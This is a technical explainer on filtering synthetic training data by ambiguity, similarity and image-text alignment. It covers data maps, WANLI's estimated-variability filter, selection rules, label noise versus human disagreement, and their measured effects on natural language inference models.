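# Filtering model-generated training data by ambiguity, similarity and image-text alignment

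## How generated training data is made and filtered

Synthetic training data is text, images or labels generated by one machine-learning model and used to train another, or the same one. Developers use it where human-written examples are scarce, expensive to label or include too few of the cases a model most needs. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two language models, reports that about 13% of the training mix for XS.2 is synthetic text, drawn from a pool of roughly 4.4 trillion generated tokens (words or pieces of words).

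Much of what a model generates is poor training data. Some answers are wrong, many examples repeat one another in slightly different words, and others are so easy that a model learns nothing from them. The usual remedy is to generate more examples than needed and train on only some of them.

### From candidates to a trained model

Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) found in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* that most published methods sample many examples from an existing language model, then filter out the poor ones. The generator is the model that writes these candidates. A scoring model, which can be a neural network or a formula, rates them, and a selection rule determines from the ratings which to keep. Developers then train a model (the trained model) on the remaining examples and test it on examples it has not seen. The yield is the share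 of candidates kept. Noise means examples whose label, answer or caption is wrong.

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Intel researchers Khan and Misri (2026) generated and filtered data to adapt Laya, a small model that reads a message and answers a question about it, such as which department should handle a ticket, by choosing from a fixed list. They gave the language model Qwen3.8-27B a category and an answer, and it wrote a batch of short messages for which that answer would be correct. The same model then read each message and chose from the list of possible answers without being told the intended one. The researchers kept a message only if the two answers matched. This left 2,818 rows for training and 1,065 items for testing, and training raised Laya's accuracy on the test items from 69.4% to 86.9%.

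A screen like this catches one-off errors, but because the same model generates and scores the data, it cannot catch an error the model makes in both steps. As a rough check for remaining errors, Khan and Misri had a model from a different family label the test items, and it disagreed with the recorded label on 3.5% of them.

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on instructions that GPT-3 itself had written. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write examples and RoBERTa, a smaller language model, to score them, then paid people to label the examples that passed the filter.

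Current pipelines tend to apply several filters in sequence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the typical ones: removal of near-duplicates, removal of text to which a reference model assigns a low probability, format checks, and scores from a judge model. The losses add up. *Agent-R²* (2026), a pipeline that builds office tasks around real files, starts with 10,000 source documents and ends with about 4,000 tasks. About 2,200 documents are dropped because they contain no usable workflow, and another 3,800 are lost while attachments are found and verified. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports a smaller decline, from 1,200 tasks to 1,119, then 1,106, then 912. The yields of 40% and 76% are hard to compare because the second pipeline gave the generator up to five attempts at each task, and its count leaves out the failed attempts.

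### Threshold, top fraction and quota

A fixed threshold keeps every candidate whose score passes a set value. In *FineInstructions* (2026), a small judge model rates each instruction-answer pair from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps those rated 4 or 5. The standard stays the same from batch to batch, but nobody knows in advance how much data will remain. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) reports that Self-Instruct's near-duplicate threshold removes about half of all generated instructions, and loosens it to pay for less discarded text.

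With a top-fraction rule, developers sort the candidates by score and keep the best half, or the best thousand. They know the size of the dataset beforehand, but the lowest score they accept varies with the batch, so the top 30% of a bad batch can still be bad. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) compares this rule with a softer version that draws examples at random in proportion to their scores, which gives middling examples some chance of being selected.

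Either rule can remove every example in a class, the set of examples sharing one label, if the generator produces that class badly or the scoring model happens to score it low. A quota prevents this by selecting within each class separately. WANLI's filter keeps half of the candidates, with equal numbers for each intended label, and *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) keeps the top 30% of images in each class. However, a quota keeps mediocre examples from a weak class in place of better ones from a strong class. It also relies on the labels that developers requested, which may not match what the generator produced.

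The rules combine easily. Laguna's workflow for web pages first rejects the clearly unusable ones, then ranks the rest, then samples with quotas.

### Scoring one example, a set, or an unlabelled pair

A judge model scores each candidate from 1 to 5 based on that candidate alone, so developers can score candidates in any order, or in parallel, and get the same results.

A filter that protects diversity, the degree to which examples in a set differ from one another, has to compare each candidate with the others, because no single example is repetitive on its own. Self-Instruct adds a new instruction to its pool only if it is sufficiently unlike every instruction already there, so the earlier of two similar instructions survives even if the later one is better. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) scores ideas individually and also compares them with one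 another. The generator estimates how likely another model would be to produce each idea from the same prompt, and the pipeline drops any idea with an estimate above 10%. It then compares the remaining ideas with a memory of all the ideas accepted so far.

When training data consists of sentence pairs labelled for similarity, the pairs can be selected before they are labelled. A collection of n sentences contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 sentences yield almost 50 million, far too many to label. Random pairs are of little help because the two sentences are rarely related. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented SBERT*, used BM25, a search-engine formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, to find the most similar sentences for each sentence in the collection. A slower, more accurate model then labelled those pairs, and all of them went into the training set.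 Thakur and colleagues also tried labelling a large random sample first, then discarding pairs until the mix of labels resembled that of the human-labelled data, which wasted the computation used to label the discarded pairs.

Gold labels come from people, and silver labels come from a model. BM25 sampling has a yield of 100% by construction, so the yield doesn't measure how many of the silver labels are right.

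Each of the four heuristics has a different idea of a good example:

- WANLI's score is high when a model's predicted probabilities for an example moved a great deal in the course of training.
- The Self-Instruct filter favours instructions whose wording, as measured by the overlap formula Rouge-L, has little in common with any instruction already in the pool.
- CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, gives a high score to an image that fits its text.
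- BM25 favours pairs of sentences that share words.

Only the CLIP score bears directly on whether an example is correct. The other three leave that to somebody else, or to nobody.

### Wrong, hard, ambiguous and disputed examples

Much of the research on this point uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). An example is wrong if its label is false. It is hard for a given model if the model seldom predicts the recorded label, and ambiguous to the model if the probability it assigns to that label varies widely between epochs, the successive passes through the training data. People disagree on an example when careful readers give it different labels, each for a sound reason. Difficulty and ambiguity depend on the model, whereas a wrong label is a fault in the data and disagreement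 comes from the language and its readers.

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) measures the difficulty and ambiguity of examples from a single training run. Confidence is the average probability the model gives to the label recorded as correct over the epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. Hard examples have low confidence and low variability, while ambiguous examples have high variability. A different model trained on the same data may sort the examples differently.

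Hard examples and mislabeled ones overlap because a good model assigns low probability to a false label. In one example from WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test of common sense, Jason falls into debt, unlike Joel, because one of them managed money badly. The recorded answer was Joel instead of Jason, and the example was among the hard ones. Swayamdipta and colleagues also flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, choosing ones the model had learned easily, and retrained the model. Confidence in the flipped examples fell, and variability rose somewhat. A wrong label can therefore make an example look hard or ambiguous, so a filter that selects ambiguous examples will keep some mislabeled ones.

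A difficult example is not necessarily mislabelled. The researchers built a simple error detector that used only model confidence, then relabelled 50 examples that it flagged and 50 that it passed in each of two datasets. Among the flagged examples, 67% in WinoGrande and 76% in the inference dataset SNLI had a wrong label or no clear answer, compared with 13% and 4% of those it passed. The other flagged examples, about a quarter to a third, were sound but hard.

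In SNLI, where several people had labelled each test item, they agreed less on items in which the model had low confidence. Once confidence was known, variability added little information about agreement, so the examples on which a model's predictions vary during training are generally not the ones people disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 language models disagreed with one another far more on texts that human coders had also disagreed about. This seems to conflict with the SNLI result, but it concerns disagreement among finished models, whereas variability measures changes in one model during training.

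Disagreement and error are the hardest pair to separate. In one WANLI example, the premise is that violent crime has dropped by almost half since 1991, and the hypothesis is that it has not dropped by half. One annotator chose entailment and the other contradiction, and both readings of "almost half" are defensible. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) designed a procedure in *VariErr NLI* to tell such cases from mistakes. Four annotators labelled 500 items and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own reason.

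One item pairs a statement that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece with the hypothesis that they can cost as much as $5. Annotators gave it all three labels. On second reading, the annotators who had chosen "entailment" and "contradiction" rejected their own reasons, leaving only "neutral". Across the dataset, 188 items contained at least one such error, yet the remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per item. Errors and legitimate disagreement were both common, often in the same item.

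Confidence and variability were of limited use in finding those errors. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one 14.7, they scored 22.8 and 22.3. GPT-4, a 2023 model that saw the annotators' reasons, scored 31.3, and a count of how many fellow annotators accepted each reason scored 46.5. The test was severe because it used a small model trained on only 500 items, but it gives little reason to use either measurement to detect errors where people legitimately disagree. Distinguishing errors from legitimate disagreement matters because, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues, clearer guidelines and better training reduce errors but don't remove genuine ambiguity, which a dataset loses if it treats all disagreement as error.

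### Yield against noise

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidates, of which 600 are usable, so that noise stands at 40%. A filter keeps 500 of them, a yield of 50%, and 400 of the 500 are usable. Noise has fallen to 20%. The filter has removed 300 of the 400 bad examples, but it has also thrown out 200 good ones. (A random choice of 500 would have kept about 300 good ones and left noise at 40%, so the score does carry information.)

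Whether the exchange is worth it depends on how much a bad example hurts and how much a good one helps. Khan and Misri measured this in their own setting by replacing a fifth of their training labels with random wrong ones. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.5%. About 1,098 clean rows would have matched the result from the 2,818 noisy rows they used. When the wrong label was always the option most easily confused with the right one, accuracy fell to 79.4%, equivalent to about 455 clean rows. Each figure rests on one training run and a fitted curve, so only the rough size is reliable. Even so, the same amount of noise lowered accuracy by more than twice as many points when the errors were plausible and consistent. A generator is probably also most likely to repeat such errors when it checks its own work.

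### Testing on familiar and unfamiliar data

Researchers can judge a filter by inspecting the data it keeps or by training a model on that data and measuring the model's performance. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, found that most evaluations use the second method. The result then depends on where the test set comes from. Swayamdipta and colleagues define an in-distribution test set as one sampled from the same dataset as the training examples, and an out-of-distribution test set as one collected independently.

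Khan and Misri's test items are all in-distribution. They came from the same generator as the training rows, cover the same nine categories and passed the same screen, so neither set includes messages on which the generator contradicted itself. Khan and Misri removed test messages that exactly matched a training row but did not search for near-duplicates. They expect accuracy on real customer messages to be lower than their figures.

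Havrilla and colleagues found in their survey that the quality of training data mattered most for in-distribution performance and its diversity for out-of-distribution performance, and that there was often a trade-off between quality and diversity. A strict filter that keeps only clean, typical examples may therefore improve a model's scores on tests that resemble its training data but worsen its performance on others.

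## Keeping examples a model wavers on: data maps and WANLI

A model goes through its training data several times, and the probability it gives to each example's correct answer changes from pass to pass. For some examples the probability is close to 1 almost from the start, while for others it swings up and down or rises late. A data map records these changes for every example in a dataset. WANLI's filter uses a version of the same measurement to choose among generated examples that nobody has labelled yet.

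### Confidence and variability

Suppose training lasts E epochs, and p₁, p₂, …, p_E are the probabilities that the model gives to an example's recorded label at the end of each one. The two measures from Swayamdipta and colleagues are then:

confidence: μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

variability: σ = √( [ (p₁ − μ)² + (p₂ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)² ] / E )

An example whose probabilities over five epochs are 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 has a confidence of 0.56 and a variability of about 0.26. An example whose probabilities are 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 has a confidence of about 0.96 and a variability of about 0.03.

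Neither number depends on the order of the epochs. If the first example's probabilities had risen steadily, as 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its variability would still be 0.26. High variability can therefore mean that the model's predictions swung back and forth, or only that it learned the example late. Late learning may be part of why such examples are useful. Many datasets contain accidental patterns, such as a word that happens to appear mostly with one label, and models learn these quickly. Liu and colleagues point out that examples that break such a pattern take more epochs to learn, so they would look ambiguous in the early epochs.

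Confidence also limits variability. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, an example with confidence μ can't have variability above √(μ(1 − μ)). This limit is about 0.20 at a confidence of 0.96 and reaches its maximum of 0.5 only at a confidence of 0.5. Highly variable examples therefore have middling confidence, but an example with middling confidence may not vary at all, since a model could give the label a probability of 0.5 in every epoch.

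Both measures are fairly stable. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained the same model on WinoGrande from five random starting points, and the scores from different runs had an average correlation of at least 0.75. A run they stopped early gave scores similar to those from a full run.

### The easy, hard and ambiguous regions

On a data map, each example is a point, with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical. Swayamdipta and colleagues drew maps for four datasets using RoBERTa-large, the bigger version of RoBERTa, and describe three regions:

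- Easy examples, at the top left, have high confidence and low variability. Most examples in all four datasets are here. In one from SNLI, the premise has a girl examining a rock and the hypothesis has two men drafting a speech, which the dataset records as a contradiction.
- Hard examples are at the bottom left. In one, a group of men are driving a blue car, and the recorded label says this implies that one woman is driving it.
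- Ambiguous examples are on the right. In one, a smiling woman in a blue apron stands in front of some bags, the hypothesis gives her a red dress, and the recorded label is neutral.

The regions have no fixed borders. Swayamdipta and colleagues rank the examples and take the top third by whichever measure they are studying. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) uses numerical cut-offs that had to be adjusted by hand for each of two collections of handwritten digits. A digit counts as ambiguous if its variability is above 0.125 in one collection or 0.1 in the other. BERT, an older model than RoBERTa, produces a WinoGrande map of much the same shape, but some examples fall in different regions.

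### Training on the ambiguous third

To find out which region is most useful, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new copies of RoBERTa-large on a third of each dataset, selected by region, and compared them with copies trained on a random third or on the whole dataset. People wrote and labelled all the examples. For each dataset, the table gives percent accuracy on an in-distribution test, then on an out-of-distribution test. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

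| Training data | Test | Random third | Most ambiguous third | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | own validation set | 73.3 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge | 85.6 | 87.6 | 86.0 |
| SNLI | own test set | 91.3 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| SNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 60.4 | 63.5 | 61.8 |
| MultiNLI | own validation set | 89.8 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| MultiNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 64.6 | 66.9 | 65.0 |
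| QNLI | own validation set | 92.7 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | 78.3 | 83.9 | 81.7 |

The ambiguous third beat the random third on every row, and it beat the full dataset on all four out-of-distribution tests. The easiest third of WinoGrande did worse than a random third, with 69.4% on the validation set and 83.9% on the Winograd Schema Challenge. (WinoGrande's own test is the harder of the two because its creators had removed the questions that simple classifiers could answer.)

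The evidence that the ambiguous third beats a random third is stronger than the evidence that it beats the full set. The Winograd test has 424 questions, so the ambiguous third's 1.6-point lead over the full set is about seven questions. The SNLI and MultiNLI figures are the best of three runs, not the average. When Liu and colleagues later trained RoBERTa-large on the 103,000 most ambiguous examples in MultiNLI, about a quarter of the dataset, it scored 65.0% on NLI Diagnostics, compared with 68.5% when trained on the full set. The earlier paper reported 65.0% for the full set, so the two papers' baselines differ by 3.5 points, as much as the two training sets do in the later paper.

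*Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (Bishnu and Gondoputro, 2022) repeated the SNLI experiment with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller model. Training on the ambiguous third gave 88.9% on SNLI's test set, which was again about a point better than a random third (87.9%), but it did not match the full set (89.8%).

Selecting data this way doesn't save computation the first time, because developers have to train a model on the whole dataset to find out which third to keep.

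### Hard examples and wrong labels

Swayamdipta and colleagues also trained a model on the hardest third of WinoGrande. It scored 77.9% in-distribution and 87.2% out-of-distribution, almost as high as the model trained on the ambiguous third. But WinoGrande is unusually clean. The error detector described earlier flagged only 31 of its roughly 40,000 training examples, compared with about 15,000 of SNLI's roughly 500,000.

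The evidence about training on hard SNLI examples conflicts. Swayamdipta and colleagues' RoBERTa-large reached 91.8% after training on the hardest third, slightly above its score with a random third. Bishnu and Gondoputro's smaller model reached 58.6% with the hardest third, 29 points below its score with a random third. They found several wrong labels among the hard examples and suspected that these partly caused the drop. But SNLI contained the same errors when RoBERTa-large trained on it, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. The smaller model may have learned less well from difficult data. Swayamdipta and colleagues also searched for the best training settings for each subset, which can prevent a run from failing.

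Another measure of difficulty picks out the same kind of example. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) compares the probability a model gives the recorded label when it sees the text with the probability it gives when the text is blank. If the text makes the label less likely, the example is hard or the label is wrong. Some of the hardest examples by this score in SNLI and in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were mislabelled.

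Removing the suspect examples has so far brought little benefit. In preliminary tests, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that cleaning WinoGrande made no large difference, as expected with so few errors. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) reports tests on Russian-language datasets in which data maps marked between 9% and 14% of examples for removal. On one dataset, removing the 256 marked examples left the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, almost unchanged at 0.644, whereas removing 256 at random reduced it to 0.585. This suggests that the map identified examples the model could do without. On another dataset, removing 4,558 examples lowered the score slightly, by 0.009.

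### Why a small set needs some easy examples

Training only on ambiguous examples fails when there are too few of them. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on progressively smaller subsets of WinoGrande, keeping the most ambiguous examples each time. Training went well with 25% of the data or more. At 17%, or about 6,900 examples, accuracy fell to chance, and restarting from different random values did not help. Training on random subsets failed only at 1%.

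The researchers then replaced a tenth of the 17% subset, roughly 700 examples, with easy ones. Training succeeded, and in-distribution accuracy was higher than for a random subset of the same size. Out-of-distribution accuracy was no better than for the random subset and sometimes worse, so the easy examples did not restore the benefit that ambiguous ones had given in larger sets. With more replacements, performance fell again. Swayamdipta and colleagues left finding the best proportion as an open problem.

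The proportion probably depends on how much data there is. With a third of SNLI (more than 180,000 examples), Bishnu and Gondoputro got 88.1% from an equal mix of easy and ambiguous examples and 88.9% from ambiguous ones alone, so the easy half was unnecessary at that size. Keeping only ambiguous candidates is therefore riskiest when the dataset is small, particularly if the model has not already learned the basics of the task from other data.

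### WANLI's four stages

WANLI is a set of natural language inference examples, each pairing a premise with a hypothesis. Liu and colleagues began with MultiNLI, a set of 393,000 such pairs written by paid workers. They worried that workers who write thousands of examples fall back on a few habits, and that models then learn those habits instead of the task. They hoped sentences from GPT-3 would be more varied.

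| Point in the pipeline | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous seeds from MultiNLI | 98,176 |
| Pairs generated by GPT-3 | 372,404 |
| Left after simple checks | 287,241 |
| Left after the ambiguity filter | 143,619 |
| Reviewed by people | 118,724 |
| Kept in WANLI | 107,885 |

In the first stage, Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI, drew up a data map and took the most ambiguous quarter of each label class as seeds. For each seed, they found the four examples with the same label that were closest to it in the model's internal representation. Such neighbors tend to need similar reasoning, even when their subjects differ. One group involved complements, such as inferring that if 5% of bus routes lose money, then 95% break even or make a profit.

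In the second stage, they put the five examples in a prompt and asked GPT-3 for another pair with the same relationship. From the group about complements, it produced the premise that 1% of seats were vacant and the hypothesis that 99% were occupied. They requested five new pairs per prompt and skipped any output that did not have a separate premise and hypothesis. They used Curie, the second-largest version of GPT-3, and the whole run cost $677.89.

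The third stage was automatic filtering. Simple checks removed about 85,000 pairs. In 79,278 of these, more than a fifth of all the pairs generated, the premise and hypothesis were identical apart from punctuation and capitalization. Most of the other removed pairs were copies of an example in the prompt. The MultiNLI-trained RoBERTa then scored the remaining pairs for ambiguity, and the researchers kept the most ambiguous half, with equal numbers for each intended label.

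In the last stage, two workers independently read each pair and either labelled it, revised and labelled it, or discarded it. Of the 300 applicants tested for this work, 69 passed and 62 contributed to the final dataset. Liu and colleagues dropped a pair if either worker discarded it, and accepted a revision only if both workers had revised the pair, because workers who could revise freely in trials had brought back the old writing habits. Only 3.5% of the final examples were revised. The finished dataset contains 29% of the generated pairs, partly because Liu and colleagues never sent about 25,000 of the pairs that passed the filter for review.

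At 12 cents per worker per pair, review cost about $28,500, more than forty times as much as generation. A filter that halves the number of pairs to review is worth having for the savings alone, if the half it keeps is at least as useful as the half it discards.

### Scoring an example that has no label

Variability as defined for data maps has two requirements that a newly generated pair can't meet. It needs the correct label, and the pair must have been in the training data while the model was learning. Liu and colleagues replaced it with what they call estimated max variability. They saved a copy of the model at the end of each epoch, ran every copy on the new pair, and computed

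σ = max over labels y of: standard deviation over epochs e of pₑ(y | x)

where pₑ(y | x) is the probability that the copy from epoch e gives to label y for the pair x. The formula works out a standard deviation for entailment, another for neutral and another for contradiction, and takes the largest. It therefore doesn't need to know which label is right.

Suppose that over five epochs the probability of entailment is 0.6, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, the probability of neutral is 0.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, and the probability of contradiction stays at 0.1. The standard deviations are 0.19, 0.19 and 0, and the pair's score is the maximum, 0.19. If people later label the pair entailment or neutral, it was ambiguous. If they label it contradiction, its ordinary variability would be 0 and its confidence 0.1, which are typical of a hard example. The maximum is never lower than ordinary variability,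 so the filter lets in some pairs on which the model alternated between two wrong answers.

The other approximation is to assume that one more training example would hardly have changed the model. This is reasonable for the model as a whole, but less so for its prediction on that example, because training pushes that prediction directly towards the recorded label.

Liu and colleagues checked the estimate by holding back 1% of MultiNLI (3,928 examples) and training on the rest. They then compared the held-back examples' estimated scores with their true variability in a model that had trained on them. The correlation was 0.527, so a linear fit to the estimate explains only about 28% of the variance in true variability. True variability itself differs between training runs, with a correlation of around 0.75 on WinoGrande, so the estimate is better than a comparison with a perfect correlation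 of 1 suggests. Still, many pairs near the middle of the ranking must have ended up in the wrong half. The check also used sentences written by people, and the estimate may be more or less accurate on GPT-3's.

### Results against MultiNLI

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI, on WANLI's 103,000 training examples, and on both together. They tested each resulting model on eight datasets collected independently of MultiNLI and WANLI. HANS tests whether a model wrongly predicts that a premise implies any hypothesis built from its words. For Adversarial NLI, people wrote examples that existing models got wrong. The figures are accuracy in percent.

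| Test set | MultiNLI | WANLI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI Diagnostics | 68.5 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| HANS | 78.1 | 89.3 | 82.0 |
| QNLI | 52.7 | 81.4 | 68.4 |
| Winograd NLI | 56.1 | 67.3 | 60.1 |
| NQ-NLI | 62.3 | 64.2 | 63.2 |
| Adversarial NLI | 32.4 | 41.1 | 36.8 |
| FEVER-NLI | 68.3 | 70.1 | 70.8 |
| BIG-Bench NLI | 64.7 | 85.2 | 70.8 |

Training on WANLI gave higher scores than training on MultiNLI on all eight tests, with about a quarter as much data. Adding MultiNLI to WANLI lowered the score on every test except FEVER-NLI, which consists of claims to check against Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues attribute this to MultiNLI's many easy examples. MultiNLI examples outnumber WANLI examples by almost four to one in the combined set, so their patterns would have dominated training.

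Accuracy also rose for T5-base, which was not used to choose the data, from 76.4% to 86.3% on HANS and from 30.6% to 38.2% on Adversarial NLI. This matters because RoBERTa-large was both the scoring model and the trained model in the main experiment, so the filter might have picked examples that helped only that model.

Adversarial NLI's examples were written to try to defeat models trained partly on MultiNLI, so the test's design favors low scores for models trained on it. The WANLI paper also reports scores for a WANLI-trained RoBERTa-large in two places, and some of them differ. The model scores 85.2% on BIG-Bench NLI in one place and 75.4% in the other, and its QNLI scores are 81.4% and 76.8%. Its scores on HANS and Adversarial NLI are nearly identical in both, so the gains on those two tests are more dependable.

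The model trained on WANLI scored 80.2% on MultiNLI's own validation set, ten points below the model trained on MultiNLI. Training on both datasets kept accuracy there at 89.9%.

### How much of the gain comes from the filter

WANLI differs from MultiNLI in at least four ways: GPT-3 wrote the sentences, the prompts used ambiguous seeds, a filter kept the most ambiguous results, and a small group of tested workers assigned every label. Comparing the two datasets measures the combined effect of these differences. Isolating the filter's effect would require labelling a random sample of the 287,241 unfiltered pairs, training a model on it and comparing that model with one trained on WANLI. Liu and colleagues did not run this or any other ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, because each version would have needed its own round of human labelling, which would have cost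 about another $28,500 at their rates.

The nearest substitute is a comparison of three training sets of 103,000 examples each: a random sample of MultiNLI, the most ambiguous part of MultiNLI, and WANLI. Models trained on these sets scored 71.2%, 74.9% and 89.4% on HANS, and 29.0%, 32.7% and 41.1% on Adversarial NLI. Choosing ambiguous examples from MultiNLI instead of random ones thus raised the score by 3.7 points on each test, and switching to WANLI added another 14.5 and 8.4. On QNLI and FEVER-NLI, the ambiguous examples did worse than the random ones. Most of WANLI's advantage therefore seems to have come from its new sentences and labels. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it used true variability on human-written text, while WANLI's filter used a rough estimate of variability on generated text.

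The ambiguous seeds may not have had much effect either. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, tried several prompts on language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, including one that showed the models easy, hard and ambiguous examples and asked for more ambiguous ones. None of the prompts consistently changed the variability of the output. WANLI's prompts were different, because each contained five examples that called for the same reasoning, so the result is only a reason for doubt.

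Synthetic data can work well without an ambiguity filter. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) generated about 685,000 inference examples in 38 kinds of text, from recipes to legal documents, and discarded only the malformed ones, which were less than 1%. The generator supplied the labels as well as the text. On TRUE, a benchmark of 11 tasks that involve checking whether one text is faithful to another, a small T5 model trained on this data did about 7% better on average than the same model trained on the best alternative among MultiNLI, Adversarial NLI and WANLI. For the largest T5 model, the gain was about 2%. The result shows that variety and quantity can produce the same kind of out-of-distribution gain as WANLI, but it doesn't show that WANLI's filter was useless, because Hosseini and colleagues had more than six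 times as many examples and much stronger generators.

Human labelling also protected WANLI from the filter's main weakness, its tendency to favour flawed examples. When a pair was confusing because GPT-3 had written a false contradiction, a worker corrected the label, which made the pair useful. Without that step, hard examples can be less useful. Lin, Papangelis and colleagues (2023), in *Selective In-Context Data Augmentation for Intent Detection using Pointwise V-Information*, found that keeping hard generated examples with unchecked labels lowered accuracy, and Lago and colleagues got their most consistent results from synthetic examples that the model usually answered correctly.

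### Disputed labels

People found many of the selected pairs difficult too. For pairs that both workers labelled without revision, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.60. To see whether a third opinion would help, two of the researchers separately labelled 80 pairs on which the workers had disagreed. The researchers agreed on only 49% of them. On 12%, the two workers and two researchers had used all three labels.

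Many of the disputes, like the earlier one over "almost half", come from the language itself. Liu and colleagues kept such pairs and chose one of the two labels at random, because they considered either label reasonable and still useful for training. They labeled the 5,000 test examples the same way, which limits how well any model can score on WANLI's own test.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SQuARe*, had the same problem when they reused WANLI's filter. They were building a Korean dataset of acceptable and unacceptable answers to sensitive questions, such as whether school meals should be free. HyperCLOVA, a language model from Naver, wrote the answers. A classifier trained on earlier labels picked the answers with the highest estimated max variability, and people labelled them. Three rounds of this produced 100,894 labelled question-and-answer pairs.

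After the first round, Lee and colleagues noticed that annotators often disagreed on the answers that were ambiguous to the classifier, so in later rounds they used an ambiguous answer as a prompt example only if all three annotators had given it the same label. This lowered the average variability of the prompt examples but concentrated them on cases that were hard for the classifier and clear to people.

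Their observation can be reconciled with the SNLI result, in which variability did little to help predict human agreement once confidence was known. Highly variable examples necessarily have middling confidence, which is associated with disagreement, so a filter that uses only variability will pick up disputed examples. People also disagree more about which answers are acceptable than about image captions, the source of SNLI's premises. Agreement on acceptability was just 0.30 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

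Lee and colleagues did not test the filter against a random selection. A classifier trained on the finished dataset was right 74.6% of the time, which they take as a sign that the dataset is challenging. Because annotators agreed so little, some of the classifier's errors probably come from the labels rather than the difficulty of the task.

### Missing contradictions

Liu and colleagues balanced the three labels twice, first when choosing the seeds and again in the filter, where each intended label supplied a third of the pairs. After human review, 37% of the training examples were entailment, 48% neutral and 15% contradiction, so more than half of the pairs that GPT-3 wrote as contradictions must have been something else.

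Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had trouble writing two sentences that conflict because it learned from text in which one sentence mostly agrees with the next. The filter could not correct this because its quotas were based on the label requested in the prompt. Applying quotas after the review could have restored the balance, but only by discarding entailment and neutral examples that people had already been paid to label.

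Hosseini and colleagues avoided the imbalance by first tuning their generator on MultiNLI, where the three labels are equally common. Contradictions made up 31% of their data.

### Patterns that survived the filter

A classifier given only the hypothesis should be right a third of the time when the three labels are balanced. If it does better, the hypotheses contain clues to the label that have nothing to do with inference. Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on hypotheses alone, after balancing WANLI's labels and cutting MultiNLI to the same size. Accuracy was 49.6% on MultiNLI and 41.6% on WANLI, so the clues were weaker in WANLI but still present. A classifier trained only on WANLI's premises reached 42.9%. MultiNLI has no such clues in its premises, because its writers supplied one hypothesis for each label for every premise.

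The words "not" and "no" helped predict the label in both WANLI and MultiNLI. Most of WANLI's other predictive words, such as "second" and "was", were new and had no obvious connection to any label. Liu and colleagues suspect that they come from GPT-3 itself, since the prompts for the three labels had slightly different wording and different examples. WANLI improved on another weakness of MultiNLI, where contradictory sentence pairs tend to be less similar in meaning than neutral ones, which gives a model a shortcut. In WANLI, similarity barely distinguishes the two groups.

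GPT-3 also wrote disproportionately about certain places. The United States accounts for 46% of the locations mentioned in WANLI, compared with 26% in MultiNLI. Europe and North America together account for 79%, compared with 71%. The ambiguity filter scores each pair separately, so it cannot detect that too many pairs are set in the same country.

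## Selecting by difficulty when no person checks the labels

WANLI relied on people to correct the labels of the pairs its filter selected. Without this correction, the model is trained on the generator's own labels, and high variability may mean either that an example is instructive or that its label is wrong.

### Wrong labels that look instructive

Suppose a developer asks a generator for a negative film review and it writes, "The plot is thin, but the cast more than makes up for it." The label "negative" is wrong. Over five epochs, the scoring model gives that label probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 as it memorises the error. A second review, also labelled "negative", opens with warm praise and ends by advising readers to stay at home. This label is right, but the model takes just as long to learn that the ending matters more than the opening, and it gives the label the same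 probabilities. Both reviews have a confidence of 0.40 and a variability of 0.23, so no rule based on these two numbers can keep one and drop the other.

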